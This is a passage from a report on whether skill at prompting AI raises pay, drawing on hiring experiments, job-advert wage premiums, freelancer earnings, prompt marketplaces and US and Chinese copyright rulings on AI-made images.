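| Expected salary | 3% above average | Average |

"Average" meant the average pay of skilled workers at the manager's own firm. A manager who picks applicant A accepts a 3 per cent higher salary in return for better prompting. The managers made about 7,800 choices, and the combinations of attributes varied enough to estimate how much weight they gave each one.

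In the researchers' model, an applicant's score V is the sum of these weights. The probability that an employer prefers A to B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Because salary is one of the attributes, the model can also put a price on each skill. An employer's willingness to pay is the extra salary that would exactly cancel out the skill's advantage:

willingness to pay = (weight of the skill) / (weight lost for each extra 1% of salary)

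High prompting skill adds about 0.50 to the score. Asking for a salary 6 per cent above average lowers the score by 1.31, or about 0.22 for each 1 per cent, so the skill is worth roughly 2.3 per cent of salary (0.50 / 0.22). Fleck and colleagues used all three salary levels and estimated 2.5 per cent.

| Compared with low skill, or with a full match | Change in the chance of being chosen | Willingness to pay |
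|---|---|---|
| Intermediate prompting skill | +4.3 points | +2.0% |
| High prompting skill | +5.2 points | +2.5% |
| Intermediate social skills | +19.9 points | +9.0% |
| High social skills | +33.8 points | +14.6% |
| Slight gap in occupational skills | −14.4 points | −6.3% |
| Considerable gap in occupational skills | −31.5 points | −13.6% |

For a worker on €45,000, high prompting skill would be worth about €1,100 a year and high social skills about €6,600. Most of the benefit of prompting skill came from having an intermediate rather than a low level. Going from intermediate to high added only half a percentage point of salary, which gives workers little reason to become experts.

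The larger figures in the table are less certain. No applicant asked for more than 6 per cent above average, so the values of 9 to 15 per cent assume that employers would react to bigger demands in the same way. They probably wouldn't, since the first 3 per cent of extra salary reduced an applicant's chances by 4.8 points and the next 3 per cent by another 9. If employers become even more reluctant beyond that, social skills are worth less than 15 per cent, though still several times as much as prompting.

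Prompting skill did not make up for gaps in occupational skills. An applicant with high prompting skill and a slight gap was about 9 points less likely to be chosen than one with low prompting skill and a full match. Fleck and colleagues also found that employers generally did not value prompting more in applicants with a gap, which they might have done if they expected AI to supply the missing knowledge. The 234 managers who made hiring decisions alone did seem to value high prompting skill more in applicants with a slight gap, but this was one of many comparisons in a small group and could be due to chance.

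Large firms, with 250 or more employees, cared more about prompting. High skill raised an applicant's chances there by almost 9 points, compared with a little over 4 in smaller firms. The results for firms that use AI are harder to explain:

| Type of AI | Effect of high prompting skill in firms that use it or plan to | Effect in other firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI in physical work, such as maintenance | +9.3 points | +3.1 points |
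| AI in other work, such as marketing or data analysis | +9.2 points | +2.3 points |
| Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or DeepL | +6.1 points | +3.5 points |

Generative AI made the least difference, which is odd because prompting is a skill for using it. This may be because the group is so broad. More than half of the firms used generative AI or planned to, and a firm that only uses DeepL to translate letters hardly needs anyone who can prompt. Firms that had used chatbots may also have noticed that their staff learned to use them quickly.

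The choices were hypothetical, and a technical problem reduced the sample. Of the 4,026 firms surveyed, only 1,709 received properly randomised pairs, and 992 of those gave usable answers. These 992 were broadly similar in size to the rest, but firms in eastern Germany were less likely to be among them.

The profiles in the experiment stated each applicant's prompting skill as a fact, whereas a real employer has to judge it from a CV and an interview. Willingness to pay is also the most an employer would offer, so one who can choose among ten applicants who all prompt well has no need to offer extra. Both points suggest that the actual premium for prompting in these firms is below 2.5 per cent.

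### Getting an interview

Other experiments seem to show a much larger effect. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs for graphic designer, office assistant and software engineer jobs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States. Listing AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Among otherwise equal applicants, those with an AI certificate from a technology company were chosen 62 per cent of the time.

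The two studies agree better than these numbers suggest. The German applicants usually differed in several ways at once, and a large difference in social skills could easily outweigh prompting. When applicants are otherwise equal, a small preference can settle the choice. If the German applicants had differed only in prompting skill, the formula above would give the better prompter a 62 per cent chance too:

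1 / (1 + e^−0.50) = 0.62

The skill could therefore give an advantage of 12 points in a close contest even if employers would pay only 2.5 per cent more for it. Stephany and colleagues didn't include salaries in their experiment, so it can't show how much employers would pay for the skill.

The applicants' AI skills also included more than prompting. Every AI-skilled applicant listed some form of prompt engineering, but office assistants also listed automated reporting and scheduling, and software engineers could list machine-learning tools such as PyTorch. In the comparisons between otherwise equal applicants, the applicant without AI skills had no extra certificate in another subject, so some recruiters may have preferred the other CV just because it listed more.

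The advantage was smallest for graphic designers. Those who listed AI skills without a certificate did little better than chance, while software engineers with a LinkedIn certificate were chosen just over 70 per cent of the time. Recruiters' written comments suggest why:

| Recruiters hiring for | Positive about AI skills | Negative about AI skills |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic designer | 49.0% | 43.8% |
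| Office assistant | 70.1% | 24.8% |
| Software engineer | 72.9% | 22.0% |

This complicates the argument that prompting will matter most in creative work. Some recruiters may think a designer who mentions Midjourney is efficient, while others may suspect that the designer can't draw.

The value of AI skills also depended on how often the recruiter used generative AI. Recruiters who used it at least weekly chose software engineers with AI skills almost 75 per cent of the time. Those who used it monthly or less chose applicants with AI skills only about 50 to 55 per cent of the time, whatever the job. If recruiters use AI more in future, the advantage could grow, at least until most applicants list the same skills.

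Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded the research, and Microsoft sells AI tools. Readers can inspect the experiment's design, so the funding isn't a reason to dismiss it, but evidence from real applications would be more convincing.

For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to real vacancies in the United Kingdom, adding advanced AI qualifications to a random selection. The qualifications had no significant effect on invitations to interview overall, though they helped in engineering and marketing. The applications went out in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the adverts hadn't asked for AI skills, so the result may not hold today, but it does show that employers don't automatically reward an AI qualification.

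### Is it the skill or what it suggests?

Employers may value prompting because it makes someone more productive, or because they take it as a sign of something else, such as curiosity or a willingness to learn. Economists call the second effect signalling. Any advantage from signalling ends once all applicants can show the skill, though prompting remains useful to them if it improves their work.

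Some of the German results look like signalling. About 44 per cent of the firms neither used generative AI nor planned to, yet managers at such firms still preferred applicants with high prompting skill. They may have taken the skill as a sign of adaptability. They could also have hoped that a new employee would introduce the tools, in which case they were paying for the skill itself.

Recruiters in the CV experiment favoured applicants who simply claimed to have AI skills, and a certificate usually added little. Stephany and colleagues describe university certificates as especially valuable for office assistants without a degree, but their estimates for this group are 1.02 for the certificate and 0.93 for the plain claim. Each has a standard error of 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If an unsupported claim works nearly as well as a certificate, every applicant has a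 reason to claim AI skills, and recruiters will eventually learn to ignore the claim.

*Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) found clearer evidence of signalling. In June 2024, managers in Norway (1,143 in total) rated invented business graduates from 0 to 12. Some profiles listed expertise in generative AI and others in Microsoft Office.

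AI expertise raised the ratings of women with high grades by 7.6 per cent but made almost no difference for men with high grades. The same skill should make a man and a woman about equally productive, so managers seem to have inferred something more from it when a woman listed it. The researchers think managers expected men to use AI anyway, so managers learned something new only from the women's profiles. In support of this, women's ratings rose only among managers who believed that male students used AI more.

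Grades still mattered more than AI expertise. Men with average grades and AI expertise scored 11.1 per cent lower than women with high grades and no AI expertise. Managers expected the same difference when they imagined hiring three years later.

Carvajal and colleagues also measured prompting skill, which hiring studies rarely do. They showed 595 Norwegian business students a picture of the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. The students wrote a prompt that would get ChatGPT to name it. A good one might be:

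> What is the name of the optical illusion in which two identical circles look different in size because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones?

The researchers ran each prompt 50 times. On average, women's prompts produced the right name 27.8 per cent of the time and men's 37.2 per cent. But among students in the top fifth by admission grade, women's prompts succeeded 46 per cent of the time and men's 39 per cent. This second comparison is less certain because only 55 per cent of the students gave a valid grade.

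The task may also have measured whether students recognised the illusion, not just how well they wrote prompts. A student who didn't realise that the two middle circles were the same size would leave out the most important fact, however well they normally wrote prompts. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain some of the gap. The students also had only one attempt and couldn't see ChatGPT's answer, whereas in ordinary use they could have corrected a poor prompt.

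A second experiment with the managers shows that employees don't always get full credit for higher productivity. Two employees did a task equally well, one in eight days and the other in six, and the managers chose which to put forward for promotion. 74 per cent chose the faster employee when they didn't know how that person had done the task, but only 56 per cent did when they knew that person had used generative AI.

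The drop came from managers whose firms did not actively encourage AI. Carvajal and colleagues suspect a stigma, but these managers could also have reasoned that the slower employee would be just as fast with the same tool. If so, they were paying for ability they thought would last and giving less weight to an advantage a colleague could soon copy. The scenario didn't include how skilfully the employee had used AI, so it can't show whether managers would reward an unusually good prompter.

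### What happened to the prompt engineer?

The prompt engineering jobs that newspapers and magazines promoted in early 2023 were still rare two years later.

Vu Quoc and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, searched LinkedIn on 7 April 2025 for job adverts in 60 countries with five exact titles: prompt engineer, data engineer, data analyst, data scientist and machine learning engineer. After removing duplicates they had 20,662 adverts, of which 72 (about 0.35 per cent) were for prompt engineers. The other adverts were all for related technical jobs, so the share of all job adverts must have been far smaller.

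The adverts for prompting specialists asked for a good deal besides prompting. Knowledge of AI made up 22.8 per cent of the technical skills mentioned and prompt design 18.7 per cent. Among the soft skills, communication made up 21.9 per cent and creative problem-solving 15.8 per cent.

A search for exact job titles misses people who do the same work under another name, such as a software developer who writes the instructions for a company's chatbot. The title could therefore be disappearing even though people still do the work. That would fit the later growth in adverts for other occupations. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that US adverts for "AI user" jobs, which ask for AI literacy or applied AI skills but not advanced ones, rose by 68 per cent in 2025. These adverts far outnumber those for people who develop AI.

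By 2026, most of the demand for people who can use AI was for accountants, marketers and other workers with an established occupation. A new job title wouldn't necessarily have raised their pay. In *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, Koll, Li and Tavares (2026) studied more than 53 million US job adverts from 2020 to 2024. They found that adverts with a new title but no new skills offered 0.3 per cent less than comparable adverts, while those with both a new title and new skills offered roughly 3.5 per cent more.

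### Why advertised premiums look so large

Headlines about AI and pay give much higher figures than the experiments do. Fortune (2025) reported an analysis by Lightcast, a labour-market data company, which found that adverts listing at least one AI skill offered 28 per cent more on average, or about $18,000 a year. Another Fortune article (2025) put the premium for two or more AI skills at 43 per cent. For the United Kingdom, the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* gives a premium of 23 per cent for AI skills, compared with 13 per cent for a master's degree and 8 per cent for a bachelor's. The 23 per cent figure comes from a study of more than 10 million adverts, and one of the study's researchers wrote the article.

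These premiums are for AI skills of all kinds. Lightcast's category includes prompt engineering, ChatGPT and summarising text, but also technical expertise with language models. In 2024, prompt engineering was only the fourth most common generative AI skill in its data. An engineer who builds AI systems and an office worker who uses ChatGPT can both count as having an AI skill, though employers have paid engineers well for decades.

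The premiums also depend heavily on which jobs are compared. PwC's US figures range from 24 per cent in government to 150 per cent in consumer markets. A supermarket chain that asks for AI skills is probably hiring data scientists or managers, while most of its other adverts are for shop staff. Learning to prompt would not raise a shop worker's pay by 150 per cent.

The pay gap between adverts that ask for AI skills and those that don't can come entirely from differences between the jobs. Suppose a retailer advertises two analyst jobs at $100,000, both requiring AI skills, and eight shop assistant jobs at $35,000, none requiring them. The adverts that require AI skills offer 186 per cent more, even if the analysts would earn the same without those skills.

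Seniority can have the same effect within an occupation. A firm may ask for AI skills when advertising for a marketing director but not for a marketing assistant. Firms that adopt new technology early may also pay all their staff more. To isolate the value of the skill, researchers have to compare adverts for the same work at the same employer.

Koll and colleagues came close to doing this. They separated skills for using AI from skills for developing it, and compared adverts from the same firm in the same year, adjusting for occupation, region and the number of skills listed. Their strictest comparison also required the adverts to share the same detailed occupation, industry and county.

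| Comparison of adverts | Premium |
|---|---|
| Fortune on Lightcast's data: any AI skill, against adverts without one | 28% |
| World Economic Forum: any AI skill, against comparable UK adverts | 23% |
| Koll and colleagues: skills for developing AI, same firm and year | 9% |
| The same skills, in the strictest comparison | 6% |
| Koll and colleagues: skills for using AI, same firm and year | 4% |
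| The same skills, in the strictest comparison | 1.4% |

The premium for skills in using AI is therefore between 1.4 and 4 per cent, close to what the German employers said they would pay for prompting. The two studies used different methods in different countries, so their agreement makes both more believable. But skills in using AI include more than prompting, and the researchers used ChatGPT to sort skills into groups, so some may be in the wrong group.

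The strictest comparison, which is within one firm and occupation, could also miss part of the benefit. If someone's skill with AI gets them a job at a better-paying firm or a promotion to a more senior occupation, they earn more because of the skill, but this comparison doesn't count the gain. The benefit could therefore be higher than 4 per cent for some people, though the adverts can't show how often this happens.

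Creative workers have a further reason to be cautious, because learning a tool that makes their job easier doesn't necessarily raise their pay. Koll and colleagues looked at all newly emerging skills, including those unrelated to AI, and found that new skills in information technology were associated with about 9 per cent higher pay, while those in media and communications were associated with 3 to 4 per cent lower pay. The researchers suggest that some new skills accompany the standardisation or automation of work.

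### What employers plan, and what people earn

In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 72 per cent of US managers planned to offer higher pay to recruits with relevant AI skills, and 42 per cent thought AI knowledge commanded a bigger premium than other technical skills (Burleigh, *Workers feared AI would kill jobs*, *Fortune*, 2026).

The survey gives the share of managers who would pay more but not how much more, so a manager who would add $500 counts the same as one who would add $20,000. Robert Half also earns money by finding staff for employers, so it benefits when they believe they must compete for scarce skills. Its operational president, Dawn Fay, said employers want people who understand where AI can add value, can build it into daily work and can use it responsibly, which is much broader than knowing how to phrase a request.

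The same article describes a "$100,000 pay premium" for AI skills, based on LinkedIn's figures. The average advertised pay is around $177,000 for AI jobs and roughly $80,000 for other jobs. This compares AI jobs with all other work, much like comparing the retailer's analysts with its shop assistants, so it is almost no help in estimating what any one person would gain by learning to use AI.

Lightcast and PwC both have a commercial interest in the subject. Lightcast sells data on the skills employers want, and its head of research warned that companies treating AI as a niche skill would struggle to compete for talent. PwC advises companies on how to introduce AI. These interests may help explain why the most striking comparisons make the headlines, though they don't make the figures wrong.

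Another PwC finding suggests that prompting is not the source of higher pay. *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) divides jobs into two groups. In the first, AI takes over basic work and leaves the expert tasks to people. In the second, AI makes the job easier for non-experts. Wages have grown 42 per cent faster in the first group since 2021. That period begins before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused all of the difference. Still, the difference is what we would expect if employers were paying mainly for expertise that AI makes more useful.

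Job adverts show what firms offer new staff before any negotiation, not what people earn. They also leave out employees who learn to use AI in their current jobs. Those employees may get much more done without receiving a rise, particularly if their manager attributes the improvement to the tool.

Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* describes a study of Danish employment records covering about 7,000 workplaces. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had brought modest productivity gains and almost no increase in pay. Their result concerns chatbot use in general, so a small group of unusually skilled users could have earned more without noticeably changing the average.

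## Can creative workers earn a living from prompting skill?

Many illustrators, writers and designers are self-employed and live on commissions, sales of their work, or licence fees. Prompting skill may help them finish more work, but their income also depends on how much clients want to buy, how many competitors they have, and whether they can stop others from copying them.

Suppose an illustrator spends ten hours on a book cover and charges £300, or £30 an hour. With an image generator, an ordinary user needs six hours to make an equally good cover, and a very skilled user needs five. If competition lowers the price until ordinary users earn £30 an hour again, a cover will cost £180. The skilled user then earns £36 an hour, 20 per cent more than an ordinary user. But even the skilled user now has to sell nearly seven covers to earn the £1,200 that four used to bring in, and prompting skill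 has little effect on how many covers clients want.

### What happened to freelancers

Changes in demand appear quickly on online freelance marketplaces because most jobs there are short. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest such marketplaces, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared how jobs and earnings changed in the occupations most exposed to AI with how they changed in less exposed ones.

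| | Writing, after ChatGPT | Design and images, after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −2.0% | −2.1% |
| Earnings per month | −5.2% | −5.2% |

These averages cover people who mostly did little work on the site. The typical freelancer started a job every two to three months and earned around $200 a month, so a 5.2 per cent loss came to about $10 a month. The study may understate the damage, since it included only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023.

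The evidence that writers lost work is clearer than the evidence that they earned less per job. Those who still found work in a given month took 4.7 per cent fewer jobs and earned 5.1 per cent less, so the average job paid about the same as before. However, the earnings estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall in pay per job.

Hui and colleagues tried several measures of quality, including past earnings, success rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and found no sign that better freelancers lost less. If anything, they lost more. In *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Hui says that each additional 1 per cent of past earnings went with a further 1.7 per cent drop in monthly income.

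The extra loss of 1.7 per cent probably applies to a writer whose past earnings were about 2.7 times a colleague's, because the study measures earnings on a roughly logarithmic scale. If it applied to each 1 per cent difference in past earnings, a writer who had earned 10 per cent more than a colleague would have lost an extra 17 per cent of income, which can't be right when the average loss was about 5 per cent. The equivalent figure for image work is 3.3 per cent. On this reading, an illustrator who had made $27,000 on the site lost about 3 per cent more of their income than one who had made $10,000. The statistical evidence is also stronger for illustrators than for writers.

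Top freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices much, which may have made AI look like a better bargain to their clients. Less successful freelancers may also have been quicker to adopt it. Hui and colleagues couldn't see who used AI, so their study can't show whether good prompters did better than bad ones, but it does show that being good at the work was not enough to protect a freelancer's income. Artists may be better than laypeople at describing pictures to a model, but they can't earn money from that skill if clients stop hiring artists.

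*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) found bigger declines by counting job adverts on a large freelance marketplace. Adverts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent compared with adverts for more manual work, and adverts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared. According to the journal version, the fall in writing and coding adverts happened within eight months of ChatGPT's release and left freelancers competing harder for the remaining jobs. Adverts can fall much further than the number of jobs per freelancer, because many adverts never lead to a hire and some freelancers leave.

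Both studies cover only the first months after the tools came out, and today's models can do far more of this work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* summarises a later study, published by Teutloff and colleagues in 2025, in which demand for writing and translation fell most for short-term jobs, while results were mixed for jobs that AI complements. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study of translators who completed fewer tasks and earned less on average after ChatGPT's release. Some freelancers gained by offering services that complement AI. For example, a translator might check machine translations of contracts instead of translating from scratch. This checking relies more on knowing the language and the law than on prompting.

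Using AI doesn't set a freelancer apart if competitors use it too. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that freelancers have readily adopted it for client work and to teach themselves new skills, though they complain about inconsistent answers and the time it takes to check them. The paper argues that falling demand may push them to rely on AI for quick results and stop learning their craft in depth, which would make them easier to replace, but it doesn't measure this effect. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes freelancers in Bangladesh as being in an "adoption bind".

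### Selling prompts

Selling prompts is the most direct way to earn money from prompting skill. On PromptBase, which opened in 2022, sellers list a prompt with sample pictures, and buyers pay to see its wording. Buyers can then change the subject of the picture and keep the style. The Batch, an AI newsletter, reported that in the site's first year prompts cost between $1.99 and $4.99, and PromptBase ran each one through the model to check that it worked.

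Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* that the 50 top sellers on PromptBase, the best-known site for selling prompts, had sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for $186,525. That is just over $4 a prompt and an average of about $410 a month for each seller, or about $330 if PromptBase's 20 per cent commission, as listed by the software directory G2 in *Prompbase*, applied to every sale. Even the site's most successful sellers were therefore earning only a small side income on average.

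Prompts are also hard to protect. A buyer can share a prompt, and the seller has to display pictures made with it, which reveal much of its content. Shen and colleagues built software that infers a prompt from a picture. One part describes the subject, and another detects which modifiers the seller probably used.

Sellers and hobbyists draw on the same stock of phrases. In a collection of 61,467 prompts, the average prompt had 11 modifiers, and "artstation" appeared more than 46,000 times. Fewer than a tenth of the 77,616 different modifiers appeared more than ten times.

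| Similarity to the original (1 = identical) | Best earlier tool | Shen and colleagues' software |
|---|---|---|
| Modifiers | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Resulting image | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The new software recovered far more of the original modifiers, but the resulting pictures were barely closer to the originals. Someone copying a seller's work could therefore get a similar picture without finding the exact words. But the similarity score may not reflect differences in style that matter to buyers, since a treasure chest generated without modifiers looked much plainer.

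After Shen and colleagues warned PromptBase, it gave sellers a tool to watermark their sample pictures. Two years later, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, got past text watermarks as well. Their software writes several captions for a picture, then tries phrases from them one at a time on a free image model, keeping those that bring the result closer to the original. On prompts from real marketplaces, its copies scored 0.912 out of 1 for similarity to the original images. Zhao and colleagues cite a $15 prompt as an example of high prices.

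People still sell prompts, but mostly as a side income. According to G2, PromptBase has more than 310,000 prompts. In February 2026, PromptBase (2026) announced a subscription for prompts that weren't selling. Subscribers pay $14 to $19 a month for ten downloads, and the seller gets $1 per download. In the company's example, a seller with 30 such prompts might make an extra $30 to $50 a month.

### Who owns a picture made from prompts?

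Creative workers can sell pictures they make with a prompt even if they can't sell the prompt itself. Copyright lets the owner of a work stop others from copying it, which matters most when the work earns money more than once. For example, an illustrator who licenses a character to a toy company needs to be able to stop other companies from using the character without paying.

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office published a report on works made with generative AI. According to the announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expression. Choosing an idea doesn't count, because copyright protects only the way someone expresses it. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control",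 as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025).

The office illustrated this with a generated picture of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details that the prompt left open and the model filled in, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and an out-of-place human hand. The office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author.

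People can still copyright what they add to AI output. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) describes two examples. Kristina Kashtanova's copyright in her graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which she made with Midjourney. Elisa Shupe's registration for a novel she made with ChatGPT covers only the selection and arrangement of the text. Others can't reproduce the book as it stands, but she could probably do little about someone who rearranged it.

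Jason Allen is testing this position in court. He made his picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* by entering prompts in Midjourney at least 624 times, picking an image from the results, retouching it in Photoshop and enlarging it. The picture won a Colorado State Fair art competition in 2022, and he applied to register the copyright that September. The Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image from his claim. Allen declined, the office refused registration, and he sued in September 2024.

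According to Romano Law, Allen says he spent more than 100 hours refining prompts, choosing among images and editing. He argues that his decisions about genre, tone, style and composition make him the author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares him to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one. It argues that the painter is still the author, even if the collector works hard and has excellent taste, and that US copyright law doesn't reward effort.

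Allen sees his 624 prompts as proof of how much he shaped the picture, while the office takes them as a sign that he couldn't make Midjourney do what he wanted. The number of prompts can't settle the question, because a wildlife photographer may take 600 pictures of a heron, keep one, and still own the copyright in it. How much of the final picture the person decided matters more, and that is hard to judge here because Allen didn't give the office his prompts.

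The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no ruling seems to have been reported since. Even if Allen loses, that might not settle whether images made with current tools can be copyrighted. The government's lawyers point out that his case doesn't concern the models released since early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to move a boat, redden a roof and remove a window has decided more of the picture than Allen could with Midjourney in 2022.

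A second lawsuit concerns an image that Ankit Sahni made by using an AI tool to give his own photograph the style of another picture. The office refused to register the image because it couldn't separate his contribution from the software's. Sahni sued in May 2026 (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026).

Chinese courts have been more generous to prompt writers. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that a man named Li owned the copyright in a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, and that someone else had infringed it by posting the picture online. The court treated Li's choice of prompts and settings as a creative contribution. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow that ruling, and later decisions have differed. A court in Changshu protected a picture that its maker had refined in Midjourney and edited in Photoshop, but one in Zhangjiagang refused to protect images of butterfly-shaped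 chairs because the designer couldn't document enough creative input.

Under the US approach, an expert prompter has no stronger claim to a picture than a beginner. The law favors people who can draw, write or edit, because they can own what they add themselves. The value of a work also doesn't depend on how much prompting went into it. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon stick figure that took seven prompts to make and became famous on the Internet.

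### Where prompting skill could pay

Skilled prompters can charge more in some kinds of creative work, but in others cheaper production mostly lowers everyone's income. Which happens depends largely on whether clients could get an acceptable result without hiring anyone.

| Kind of work | Likely effect on income | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short articles, simple translations, generic illustrations | Lower for most people | Clients can make an adequate version themselves |
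| Advertising campaigns, brand designs | Higher for some | Clients need someone to interpret the brief, find faults and make revisions |
| Characters and picture series for licensing | Depends on ownership | In the US, prompts alone don't give the maker copyright |
| Portraits or novels bought for the sake of their maker | Little effect from prompting | Buyers are paying for a particular person's work |

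The freelance studies directly support only the first row, and their evidence is much stronger on job losses than on prices. The other rows are inferences. The second fits the finding that professionals agree fairly well about faults in finished advertisements, so a client has some way of recognising good work. But many recruiters had doubts about graphic designers who listed AI skills, and clients may share them.

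Zhang, a researcher who studies the surge in new apps since coding agents appeared, predicted in Fortune (2026) that consumers will turn to the aspects of products where humans matter more. If so, some artists may earn more by showing that they made something by hand than by prompting well. But in an experiment with imitations of famous authors, lay readers preferred the AI's writing when they didn't know where it came from.

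How freelancers charge also affects what they gain. A designer paid a fixed £2,000 for a brand design keeps the benefit of finishing in three days instead of five, at least until competitors lower their prices. A designer on a daily rate earns less for the same job unless they raise their rate, which means persuading the client that three days of skilled work are worth what five used to be.

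## Would a lasting skill gap become a lasting pay gap?

Even if some people stay better than others at working with AI, they may not earn more for it. Suppose a copywriter at an agency learns to write 12 product pages a week instead of 10, at the same quality. The agency sells two more pages and at first keeps all the extra money, because the writer's salary hasn't changed.

### How higher output reaches pay

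The writer can ask for a rise, but the agency has little reason to agree unless a competitor would offer more. A competitor will do that only if the skill is scarce and hard to learn. If its own staff could reach 12 pages after an afternoon's training, it would pay for the training instead. The competitor also needs evidence of the skill, and a portfolio shows how good the pages are but not how long they took. If the extra pages come from the agency's templates and client notes, the writer can't take that advantage to another job.

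As with the illustrator's book covers, competition may also pass the gain on to clients through lower prices.

AI suppliers can also take a share of the gains. Anthropic found that a typical work conversation used about twice as many tokens when its tasks came from the best-paid third of occupations as when they came from the worst-paid third. A supplier that charges by the token therefore earns more from valuable work, although competition between suppliers limits what each can charge.

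According to ZipRecruiter's *The Unproven Promise of AI*, American workers' share of what the economy produces has fallen steeply since the end of the dot-com boom, so AI can't have started the decline.

### A 20 per cent advantage that spreads

Suppose 100 freelance copywriters each write 10 pages a week at £80 a page, and so earn £800 each. Some then learn to write 12 pages a week. Clients still spend £80,000 a week in total, so the price of a page falls as the number of pages rises.

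| Writers with the skill | Pages a week | Price of a page | Weekly pay with the skill | Weekly pay without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | £80.00 | – | £800 |
| 5 | 1,010 | £79.21 | £950 | £792 |
| 50 | 1,100 | £72.73 | £873 | £727 |
| 95 | 1,190 | £67.23 | £807 | £672 |
| 100 | 1,200 | £66.67 | £800 | – |

The first five writers to learn the skill earn 19 per cent more than before. When only five writers still lack it, those five earn 16 per cent less than before. Once everyone has it, the first five are back to earning £800, and clients get 1,200 pages for the price of 1,000.

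Skilled writers earn 20 per cent more than unskilled ones at every stage, because they sell 12 pages for every 10 an unskilled writer sells, at the same price per page. But the gap changes over time from a bonus for having the skill to a penalty for lacking it.

The result depends on how clients respond to lower prices. If they order many more pages, total spending rises and the writers keep part of the gain. If they need only a limited number, total spending falls, and even skilled writers could earn less than £800.

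Salaries rarely fall, so among employees the same process would show up mainly as smaller rises and lower starting pay. There are signs of something like this. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared US jobs by how exposed they are to generative AI. Moving from the least to the most exposed tenth of the range was associated with 4.9 per cent lower wages and, in a second dataset, 10.8 per cent lower starting wages. The study found no detectable change in employment, but people in exposed jobs moved between employers less often, which suggests other employers were not competing hard to hire them. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) describes a similar pattern in neighbourhoods with many exposed jobs, where wages stagnated while the supply of labour surged.

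By contrast, *Augmented Human Capital* (2026) estimates that the premium for work that AI augments is 19 times as large near the top of the pay scale as near the bottom. All three studies compare occupations or places, so they can't show what happens to the pay of someone who prompts better than a colleague.

### What happened with computers

Economists had a similar argument about computers in the 1990s. Krueger (1993) estimated in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar workers who didn't. The share of workers using one had risen from 24.6 per cent in 1984 to 37.4 per cent in 1989.

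Krueger's basic equation was

ln W = βX + αC + ε

where W is hourly pay, X stands for things like education and experience, C is 1 for people who use a computer at work and 0 for everyone else, and ε covers whatever the data leave out. The premium is e^α − 1. As Krueger's 1991 working paper shows, it shrinks as the comparison gets closer:

| Workers compared in 1989 | Premium for computer users |
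|---|---|
| All workers | 38% |
| Similar education, experience, sex, union membership and so on | 21% |
| Also in the same broad occupation | 18% |
| Also in the same narrower occupation and the same industry | 11% |

In the second comparison, a year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 per cent higher pay. Using a computer therefore seemed to be worth as much as two and a half years of school, which is hard to believe because many office workers learned the skill on the job.

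Krueger tested whether employers might have given computers to people who were already worth more. People who used a computer only at home earned about 7 per cent more than non-users, while those who used one only at work earned about 18 per cent more. He argued that if computer use were just a sign of being clever or keen, the two groups should have earned similar premiums. Among secretaries, computer users earned 6 per cent more than non-users in 1984 and 9 per cent more in 1989.

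Krueger also had temporary employment agencies surveyed by phone, and 83 gave at least partial answers. They put typical pay at $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without. Most agencies trained secretaries before placing them, and nearly always paid for the training themselves. Krueger took this as a sign that the skill was valuable. The agencies' willingness to pay also suggests that the skill was quick to teach, since temps could leave at any time and a long course would have been a poor investment.

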